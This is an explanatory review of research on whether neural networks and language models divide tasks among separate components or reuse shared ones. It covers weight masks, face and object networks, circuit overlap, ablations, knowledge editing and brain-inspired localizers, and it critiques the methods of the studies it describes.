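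A separate score, *M*, measures how far each weight's effect is concentrated on one task. If *p* is a task's share of the weight's total effect, the score for that weight is

(Σ*p*² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

where the sum runs over the five tasks. A weight that affects one task scores 1, one that affects two tasks equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. *M* is the average over a layer's selected weights, with more influential weights counting for more.

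Without a penalty, the median *M* was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With the moderate penalty, it was 0.44 for the second layer and 0.48 for the third. With the strong penalty, it rose from 0.52 earlier in training to 0.88 for the third layer, while the first layer stayed weakly specialised.

This pattern resembles Csordás and colleagues' result, since the tasks share weights near their common inputs and separate near their individual outputs. But without the penalty, the third layer was no more specialised than the first, so separate outputs alone were not enough to divide the hidden layers in this network.

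The kind of penalty also mattered. Compared with an L1 penalty of the same nominal strength, an L2 penalty produced larger subnetworks that preserved their tasks less well, and a lower *M* in the deeper layers. An L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, so it eliminates weak contributions, whereas an L2 penalty, based on squared weights, pulls less as a weight shrinks and leaves many small weights in place. The difference probably comes from removing weak connections rather than from shrinking weights in general.

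The researchers also joined the subnetworks by feeding the addition subnetwork's output, along with *a*, into the multiplication subnetwork, which should then give *a*(*a* + *b*). Under the stronger penalties, the joined subnetworks matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that function without retraining. They worked reasonably well even in networks trained without a penalty.

So the subnetworks can be reused, but this doesn't show that the intact network reuses them. The experimenters rounded the intermediate result from one subnetwork to binary digits and moved it to the other. This means they did the routing themselves, which is hard for networks to learn according to Csordás and colleagues.

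### Faces and objects

The boundaries between arithmetic tasks are artificial. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied a division that also exists in the human brain, which has regions that respond mainly to faces. They trained one image classifier, VGG16, both to identify individual faces and to categorise objects. The network had no prior information about which images or tasks belonged together.

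They ranked the network's filters by how much ablating them impaired each task. According to Miao (2025), who later worked with the same network, the tasks covered 1,714 people and 423 object categories, and the ablations removed the top 20% of filters for each task in the last convolutional layer. Ablating the filters ranked highest for face or object recognition mainly impaired that same task.

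Ranking filters by the losses from ablation could have exaggerated the dissociation, but each ranking considered only one task, so it did not favour filters that spared the other. A filter that mattered greatly to both tasks would have ranked high on both lists, and ablating the top filters on either list would have damaged both tasks.

The separation between tasks grew with depth. A figure in Medical Xpress' *The spontaneous emergence of brain-like functional specialization in neural networks* (2022) shows an index of task segregation rising after the first convolutional layers to a maximum of 0.75. Dobs and colleagues generated images that strongly activated particular filters, and the images for later layers had features more specific to one task. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* compares this to the brain, where early steps in recognising a face use general visual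 machinery and later ones use parts dedicated to faces.

As a control, the team trained networks on objects together with food or cars instead of faces. Dobs reported in a talk that these networks separated the two tasks less than networks trained on objects and faces. Training on two sets of labels is therefore not enough to produce the full effect.

Faces differ from objects in two ways, though, and either could have caused the separation. Face images all have the same basic layout, and identifying a person requires finer distinctions than telling a chair from a dog. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks that could help tell these explanations apart. One was trained on the same face and object images as the original network, but with all faces labeled as a single category.

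Researchers trained networks on different tasks to explain why people see faces in ordinary objects. Only the network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects relied on face-like features, such as eyes, when it classified these objects as faces. The training task therefore affected which features the network used, even when the images were the same. Repeating the ablations in these networks would show whether the training task also affects how far different tasks use different parts of the network.

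MIT News quotes Nancy Kanwisher, a member of the team, as saying that a separate face system is "what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a system without any built-in preference for faces, but not that separation makes the network better. In the double-addition experiment, training also separated the tasks, even though a single adder would have been more efficient. A better test would compare the face and object network with one in which both tasks had to share the later layers.

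### Two modules with few links

Béna and Goodman built structural modularity into a network and tested whether functional modularity followed. The network had two recurrent modules, each with 25 fully connected units, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether the digit was odd or even.

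*Q*, the measure of structural modularity introduced earlier, depends here only on *p*, the fraction of possible connections that link the modules in each direction. There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections each way:

| Connections each way | *p* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman trained probes to recognise each digit from each module's activations. They rescaled the probes' accuracies so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. For each module, they then subtracted the score for the second digit from the score for the first, which gives a difference between −1 and 1. The network's specialisation is half the absolute gap between the two modules' differences. For example, if one module scores 0.9 on the first digit and 0.5 on the second, and the other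 module scores the reverse, the differences are 0.4 and −0.4, and the specialisation is 0.4.

Even with *Q* above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply as *Q* approached its maximum of 0.5. The table suggests that this is because the modules can still communicate easily at high *Q*. A *Q* of 0.45 leaves 31 connections in each direction for a message that needs one bit. Most of the reduction in communication happens while *Q* barely changes, so plotting specialisation against the logarithm of *p* shows the relationship more clearly.

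Two other measures gave similar results. The first compared activations across inputs that shared one digit. For the second, Béna and Goodman trained a new readout to recognise both digits from both modules, then masked one module and measured the loss for each digit. Like the probes, this ablation measures where a new readout can find information about the digits. It doesn't directly test what the original network used to choose its answer, so the modules may have been more specialised in what they used than in what they contained.

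The measure can also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one as its answer, one module often produced most of the answers while the other supplied information. The module producing the answers needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this arrangement is arguably a form of specialisation. Specialisation was higher when the modules shared an output.

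Specialisation depended on the inputs. It was much lower, though still present, when both modules saw both digits. It also fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be the same, since one digit then reveals a lot about the other. It was stronger when the modules had to recognise letters from two different sets. Similarly, the sparsity study argues mathematically that, in a simplified linear model, strongly correlated features are harder to assign to separate tasks.

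Modules specialised more when connections or units were scarce, but which mattered most depended on whether the modules shared inputs. With separate inputs, the number of connections between modules mattered most, because a module could learn about the other digit only through them. With shared inputs, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when each had too few units to recognise both digits. A narrow layer of five units between the modules and the output also increased specialisation.

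Specialisation also changed within a trial. When the modules communicated through many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level. With noisy images, which supplied new information at every step, it kept falling. When the digits appeared at random times, a module began to represent its own digit once that digit appeared, or the other module's digit if only that one was visible. A module that looks specialised early in a trial may therefore look general by the end, and ablating it for the whole trial would not reveal the change.

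### Why scarcity can separate tasks or merge them

Béna and Goodman's result seems to contradict another experiment by Csordás and colleagues. They trained a feedforward network on many tasks in sequence, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different fixed way. After each task, they froze the weights that its mask had selected and left the rest free for the next. They gave each task a new first layer, which could unscramble the pixels, so every task could have used the same later layers.

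Yet the tasks shared few weights until free weights ran out, starting in the output layer, which had the fewest. The researchers could force more sharing in later layers by starting each new mask with a high probability of keeping old weights. Scarcity therefore led to sharing in this network, whereas Béna and Goodman found that it led to specialisation in theirs.

I think both results have the same cause, which is that scarcity removes duplicates. The duplicates were arranged differently in the two networks:

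| Network | With plenty of room | With little room |
|---|---|---|
| Two modules that both see both digits | Each module can recognise both digits | Each module recognises mainly one digit |
| Scrambled digits | Each task has its own version of the later layers | Tasks share the later layers |

In the two-module network, the duplicates put both jobs in both regions, so removing them leaves one job in each region. With the scrambled digits, the duplicates gave each task its own copy of the same job, so removing them leaves one copy that all the tasks share. This is compatible with Béna and Goodman's suggestion that a network with abundant resources is under no pressure to share or reuse them.

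Sharing doesn't require scarcity, however. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in recurrent networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise. Their tasks used the same stimulus inputs and output units. Tasks that required remembering a direction therefore received and reported it in the same form, which left little routing to learn. The tasks were also trained together, whereas a network learning each set of scrambled digits had to use weights left over from earlier tasks or adapt to frozen ones.

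"Sharing" also meant something different in these recurrent networks. Driscoll and colleagues asked whether tasks performed on different trials used the same step, whereas Béna and Goodman asked whether one module contained information about two digits presented at the same time. Sharing between tasks is compatible with specialisation between steps, because many tasks can use the same cluster specialised for memory.

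A penalty on weights could in principle favour either shared or separate parts, since reusing a function across tasks and cutting weak links between tasks both save weights. In the sparsity study, the deeper layers became more specialised, while the early layers kept more of their shared computation. Training might also separate tasks because they interfere with each other, an explanation researchers have also proposed for language models.

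Repeating the double-addition experiment in smaller and smaller LSTMs could test whether spare capacity allows a network to learn a second adder. If it does, the smallest networks that can still learn the task should use the same hidden weights for both pairs, and removing the weights used for pair 1 should also stop the network from adding pair 2. If shrinking the networks stops them from learning the task before it makes them share weights, routing is probably the greater obstacle to sharing.

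## Do language models reuse the same components for different tasks?

Language models use the same input and output for every task, so the routing problem that may have stopped Csordás and colleagues' networks from reusing an adder should matter less for them. Researchers have looked for reuse mainly by finding a circuit for each task and counting the components that two circuits share. The counts are often high, but a shared component may do different things in each circuit, or something so general that every task needs it.

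### Names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made an early comparison of the components GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In the indirect-object task, the text mentions two people, repeats one name, and stops where the other belongs, as in "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The prompts are worded very differently, but both tasks involve noticing a repeated word and copying something from earlier in the text.

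They used path patching, a form of activation patching that works backwards from the answer. It first finds the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The two circuits had similar steps:

| Step | Indirect objects | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Largely the same heads |
| Use it to guide the copying | Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
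| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Largely the same heads copy the colour |

Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of the repeated name were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads the same sizes as these circuits would share about two.

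GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their signal over the colours without favouring the wrong ones, so the signal didn't help the model choose correctly. To test whether the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the network behaved as it does in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

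This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because the researchers used one circuit to predict how an intervention would affect another task. It doesn't show that the intact model solves the colour task by inhibition, since they had to correct the signal themselves.

The overlap should also be measured against a baseline of how much unrelated tasks share. Merullo and colleagues cite a circuit for comparing numbers, which other researchers found in GPT-2 Small, a smaller model. That circuit had almost nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit, but a single task in a different model is a weak baseline. Merullo and colleagues also patched only attention heads, so their results cannot show whether the tasks shared MLP blocks.

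### Building one circuit from others

If tasks share computations, researchers should be able to assemble a circuit for one task from the circuits for others. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" reproduces the string, "echo" also repeats its last symbol, and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols.

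For each operation, they learned a mask like that of Csordás and colleagues, but over activations instead of weights. They trained the mask so that the network would still reproduce its full output when the removed activations were replaced with their means. They tested the method on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose correct circuits they knew, and it recovered every unit in those circuits.

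Each circuit for an operation on a single string closely matched the full network on its own task, scoring above 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical outputs. The circuits for echo, swap and repeat (which outputs the string twice) could also copy, as expected if these operations include copying. The researchers then used set operations to combine circuits, such as union, which keeps every unit that is in either circuit. Some combinations could perform operations that the original circuits could not.

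These tests show that the chosen units are enough for a task, but not that the network needs them. Failures on other tasks are also ambiguous. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the echo circuit on other operations, they kept replacement values averaged over echo prompts, all of which contain the word "echo". Those values could still have carried the instruction to echo, so the circuit might have failed because of that instruction rather than because it lacked the right units.

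All ten operations are related by design, so the study can't show how much two unrelated tasks would overlap.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made that comparison across six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They studied two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

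They used both the averaged-gradient method described earlier, called EAP-IG, and relevance patching (RelP), which computes a modified gradient that treats some quantities, such as the attention pattern, as constants. With each method, they found circuits made of whole components and circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

They also measured how consistently a circuit describes its task. Reuse is the average share of each example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 21/24, or 87.5%. The main results were:

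| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The same components matter across examples of a task, but ablating them harms the task only slightly more than ablating another task's components. By contrast, ablating a task's own neurons harms it much more than ablating another task's neurons, but the task's own neurons make up only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example.

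The gap of 5.4 points comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

Part of the overlap between component circuits was unavoidable. In the Gemma models, each example's circuit had 24 components, and EAP-IG selected almost all of them from the 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models were less constrained to overlap, and any two shared about half their components. The average gaps in those models were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points, so the lack of specificity isn't unique to Gemma.

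A floor effect could also have hidden some task specificity. In the Llama models, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, and ablating them would probably reduce performance on any task to chance.

As a partial check, Li and Subramani ran smaller ablations, using only the components that appeared in every example's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the components that both tasks shared and those that belonged to one task alone. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Many of these exclusive components may be noise from the attribution method, or they may contribute to the task without being able to support it alone.

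By contrast, ablating the components used only for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Even the smallest circuits, made from the top 1% of components, were specific to addition in most of the models. Some components therefore seem to be dedicated to arithmetic.

The neuron circuits could have looked more specific because they were smaller. When the researchers built circuits from the top 30% of each example's neurons instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. Size therefore explains some of the contrast with components, but probably not all.

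### What the circuits leave out

The indirect-object task was the clearest exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using sparse features (learned directions) instead of neurons, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the features that mattered most to each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely.

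Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A circuit that includes only the recurring features can therefore miss the part of the computation that produces the answer.

Sparse features mostly behaved like neurons, with high specificity but low consistency. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Most of the increase in reuse over neurons came from addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

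The two attribution methods also gave different estimates of which components matter. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The component circuits they found for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks (0.56 on average).

This makes it risky to treat any one list of components as the model's circuit for addition. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable, because it appeared with both methods and with mean ablation as well as zero ablation. However, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required a long answer or several steps, so larger models or harder tasks could give different results.

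### What a shared component might be doing

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The researchers recorded where the heads directed their attention from the last token of the prompt:

- A head in layer 4 gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, nearly eight times as much as to the body of the prompt. Heads often do this when they have little to move.
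- A head in layer 9 divided its attention between that marker and the body, with relatively high attention to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.
- A head in layer 15 gave 74% to the body. It attended strongly to digits in addition, to "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and to names in the indirect-object task.

The head in layer 15 is reused in the sense that it seems to collect whatever information the current task requires. But this doesn't mean the model uses the same algorithm to add numbers and to name indirect objects. Attention patterns show where a head collects information, but not what it does with that information. The role of the 14 MLP blocks remains unexplained. They may do general work that all later processing depends on, such as converting tokens into a useful form.

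An MLP block can also appear in two circuits without the tasks sharing anything inside it. Each block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If addition and science questions use different neurons in the same block, their circuits share a component but no neurons. This fits Li and Subramani's results. In every model, the Jaccard index between neuron circuits was at most 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Because of superposition, two tasks could even use the same neurons along different directions.

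The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself establish a common algorithm. Their intervention is stronger evidence of one, because it tested how particular heads affect one another in both tasks.

### One head, two outputs

An attention head applies the same weights to whatever its input contains, so one head can supply different information in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated each head's output as the model's final vector and converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For some heads, the highest-scoring tokens described the task. For head 25 in layer 16, they included "cities" and "towns" on prompts that asked for a capital city, and "companies" and "firms" on prompts that asked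 who makes a product.

One study compared attention heads called lexical task heads across two styles of prompt. The first describes the task in an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and the second demonstrates it with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles.

The criteria were generous, since a head qualified on a prompt if just one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words for the task, and qualified for a style if it did so on at least 10% of the prompts. A causal test provides stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over prompts in one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from either style improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations of the same heads from a related task,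 such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

The two prompting styles therefore share both the heads and what the heads represent, while related tasks may share only the heads. Both cases would qualify as reuse if researchers only counted common components. The heads accounted for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work on a different kind of task representation, in which instructions and examples used mostly separate heads. The degree of sharing between prompting styles therefore depends on which part of the process researchers examine.

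Different tasks usually come with different text, which is a problem for most comparisons between them. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the text almost constant. Each prompt described a graph by stating which of three links existed between points A, B and C. In one task the model judged whether the first fact in a list was true of the graph, and in another it judged the second fact, so only the number in the question changed.

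They then changed the task without changing the question by adding the average difference between early activations in the two tasks while the model processed a question about fact 1. Both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered as if the question had been about fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two facts required opposite answers. Random edits of the same kind never changed the answer.

To see whether particular heads changed too, the researchers switched each fact between "present" and "absent" and measured the squared change in a head's output. A fact's response share is its percentage of the total across the three facts, so if the squared changes are 1, 8 and 1, fact 2 has a share of 80%. After the edit, fact 2's share rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in two selected heads in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in two heads in Qwen. The weights and the written question stayed the same throughout.

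Whether these heads changed roles depends on how one describes the role. A late head that only passes on the answer would respond to fact 1 when the answer depends on fact 1 and to fact 2 when it depends on fact 2, so its role would be the same in both tasks even though it carries a different fact. Restoring either head's pre-edit output recovered less than 2% of the shift in the answer, so neither head was important on its own.

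The heads' effects on later components also changed with the task context, much more in Gemma than in Qwen. The researchers nudged the output of an earlier head and recorded how a later head responded, with and without the edit. They used these responses to predict the effect of a separate change to the earlier head. Predictions based on the current task context had less squared error than predictions that averaged over both contexts, by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen.

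Ablating the same head in two tasks may therefore remove different information. If the model then fails at both tasks, both depend on the head, but they may depend on different information from it.

### Reuse across different inputs

Some attention heads keep their influence when the inputs change greatly. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M strings with varying numbers of the symbols B and C, and looked for heads through which the balance of the symbols affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated eight of these heads in a task where the model read sixteen ordinary sentences, such as "the item is open", and judged which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

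The result suggests reuse but doesn't establish that the heads weigh evidence in both settings. Both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", and the search first ranked heads by how directly they favoured one answer token over the other. The heads might mainly handle the final choice between those two words.

Reuse also depended on the order of the symbols. The researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads selected for one ordering with averages from prompts with the opposite balance of symbols. On another ordering, the replacement sometimes reproduced most of the effect of changing the balance, but sometimes predicted that effect worse than making no change. A circuit can therefore fail to generalise between two arrangements of the same symbols, even though some of its heads matter in a task written in ordinary English.

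### Changing one capability and sparing the rest

Deleting a capability's circuit would be the simplest way to remove it, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that deleting whole components would usually harm many other tasks too. Deleting individual neurons is more selective but still affects other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neurons for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, and ablating the circuits for the colour and science questions removed 55% to 72% of accuracy on those tasks. But these four tasks also lost an average of 26% to 31% of their accuracy when the researchers ablated another task's neurons.

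Some of that collateral damage may come from setting neurons to zero. When the researchers set them to their mean activations instead, the average specificity gap of EAP-IG's neuron circuits rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points. A capability might also survive ablation in neurons that matter only for some examples, as the ability to do the indirect-object task did.

Editing can be more selective than deletion because it adjusts a component without removing it. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two small matrices, *A* and *B*, to a weight matrix *W*. For an input *x*, the output becomes

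*Wx* + *cBAx*

where *c* is a constant. If *Ax* is zero, the output is exactly what it was before. An edit can therefore change a shared component's response to one fact and leave its response to everything else alone, provided that the inputs lie along suitable directions. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used circuits to decide where to make such edits. They wanted to fix a failure in which a model can learn a new fact but not reason with it. For example, it might correctly name a country's new prime minister but still give the old answer when asked which party the prime minister leads. Their method, MCircKE, finds a circuit for the whole chain of reasoning and trains LoRA matrices only on the modules inside it.

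In GPT-2 XL, LoRA with this restriction reached 49.0% accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 25.6% without it. ROME, an older method that edits a chosen location, reached 61.5% on the new facts but only 12.5% on questions that built on them. Finding where a model stores a fact was therefore not enough to change how the model used it.

To measure side effects, Zhao and colleagues compared scores before and after editing on two general tests, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and CSQA (commonsense questions):

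| Editing method | Change on CSQA (%) | Change on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCircKE | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ROME | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| CaKE | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| LoRA without restriction | 1.24 | 0.34 |

Limiting LoRA to the circuit reduced both side effects. But AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions of an edit instead of confining it to a circuit, did about as well on CSQA. CaKE, which trains the model on extra examples of reasoning with the new fact, did about as well on MMLU. So the table gives little reason to think that finding a circuit is the only way, or clearly the best way, to protect other abilities.

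The tests may also miss the most likely damage. A small change in an overall score can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. A model that scores near chance on MMLU, as GPT-2 models usually do, also has little room to score lower. A more demanding test would measure performance on tasks that use the same components as the edited fact, and on similar facts. Li and Subramani cite earlier evidence that edits can be less specific than they appear, and that finding which components cause a behaviour doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it.

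Researchers would also need to repeat these tests in several contexts. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on questions about whether two links were both present, then made the same change to one head's output in different prompts. The squared response in a later head was larger when the link represented by the change could affect the answer than when it could not, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen. The same change to a head may therefore look harmless on one prompt but have a larger effect on another.

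## Do language models use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning?

Most circuit studies compare a few tasks that are easy to score. Other researchers have chosen tasks to match known divisions in the human brain. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas lose much of their language, but they can usually still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe. If a language model has similar divisions, ablating the parts it uses for grammar should spare its reasoning, and ablating the parts it uses for one kind of reasoning should spare the other kinds.

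### A localizer for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the localizer described earlier to look for language units in 18 models. They compared each unit's responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, and selected the units that most reliably responded more strongly to the sentences. Each unit was a single number in the residual stream after a particular layer, so Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, has 131,072 units.

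They then ablated the selected units in ten models. Ablating the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. After the top 1% were ablated, the models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally after a random ablation.

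AlKhamissi and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models have specialised units for different kinds of reasoning. The brain's multiple-demand network is more active on hard problems than on easy ones, whatever the subject, and its theory-of-mind network is active when people think about mental states. The researchers looked for equivalent units in language models by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Ablating the candidate multiple-demand units affected the hardest questions most, as expected of such a network, in only three of ten models. They found specialised theory-of-mind units in four of ten.

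The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used one test for each ability and always ablated 1% of the units. Any of these choices could have hidden a specialised system. The theory-of-mind localizer also used only ten stories of each kind, which is enough for a brain scan but may be too few for a model with over 100,000 units.

Ablating the language units did not reproduce the human pattern either. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails every task given as text. Their evidence therefore shows that language tasks depend on these units, but not that reasoning can work without them.

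In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared the circuits that language models use for formal and functional tasks. Formal tasks test grammar and word meanings, and functional tasks require the model to reason or recall facts. According to Han and colleagues, the study found some separation between the two, but its functional category combined abilities that depend on different networks in the brain.

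### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues divided reasoning more finely. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each of which they matched to a brain network:

- **Language (8 tasks):** for example, choosing "stand" or "stands" to agree with "the actresses".
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** nine in arithmetic, four in logic, and seven in code and simple algorithms.
- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, predicting whether a rubber duck floats or sinks.
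- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, inferring how someone feels after winning a competition.

One study examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. For each task, it used attribution patching to pick the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, then measured the Jaccard index between every pair of lists. The average was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In every model, same-domain tasks overlapped more, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9.

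The researchers ablated the neurons selected for one task while testing the model on another, replacing the neurons' activations with counterfactual values from the second task's paired inputs. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning. That domain has 20 tasks, which form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, and it also had the largest losses. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. The full figures, with losses in points, are:

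| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence that language models use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning is strong for language and formal reasoning and weakest for social reasoning. Scores on social tasks fell by 7.9 points when the researchers ablated neurons from other social tasks, and by 3.7 points when they ablated neurons from other domains. Neither comparison for social ablations was statistically significant (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146), though the overlap result was.

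The researchers also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels, and compared the groups with the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.78, so the groups were close to the intended domains. However, the researchers had cut the tree of clusters into exactly four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups. Arithmetic, logic and code might separate just as clearly if the method allowed more groups.

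### Near-duplicate tasks

Some tasks within a domain are so similar that shared neurons are weak evidence about the domain as a whole. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each presented once in digits and once in words. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied a localizer to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement recruit the same units. The overlap between Han and colleagues' language tasks may therefore come largely from a mechanism for agreement, which is much narrower than a language system.

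Comparing different kinds of task in one domain, such as arithmetic and code, is more informative than comparing near-duplicates. Han and colleagues report that these different kinds of task share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains do. Averaging overlap and ablation losses separately for these pairs would show how much of the domain effect remains without the near-duplicates.

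### Could wording or answers explain the groups?

Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, since physical problems mention materials and social problems mention feelings. Han and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping the tasks according to the similarity of their prompts. They measured similarity in four ways:

| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Agreement with the four domains |
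|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Which words occur | 0.12 |
| GloVe | Average word meanings | 0.36 |
| SBERT | Sentence meanings | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | The model's initial vectors for the tokens | 0.04 |
| Neuron overlap | The top 0.1% of neurons | 0.78 |

None of these measures recovered the domains nearly as well as neuron overlap did. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicted neuron overlap from prompt similarity and from whether two tasks were in the same domain. Being in the same domain predicted more overlap whichever similarity measure they used, but the extra overlap was only 0.14 standard deviations with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. So sentence meaning accounts for a good part of the effect, though perhaps not as much as the drop suggests. Problems that require similar reasoning tend to have similar meanings, so controlling for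 meaning also removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

These controls used only the prompts, so they don't rule out an effect of the answers. Arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks require a number, while most of the emotion tasks require an emotion word. The attribution scores came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Neurons that make one number more likely than another could therefore rank highly on both arithmetic and code, even if the model solves the two kinds of task in different ways.

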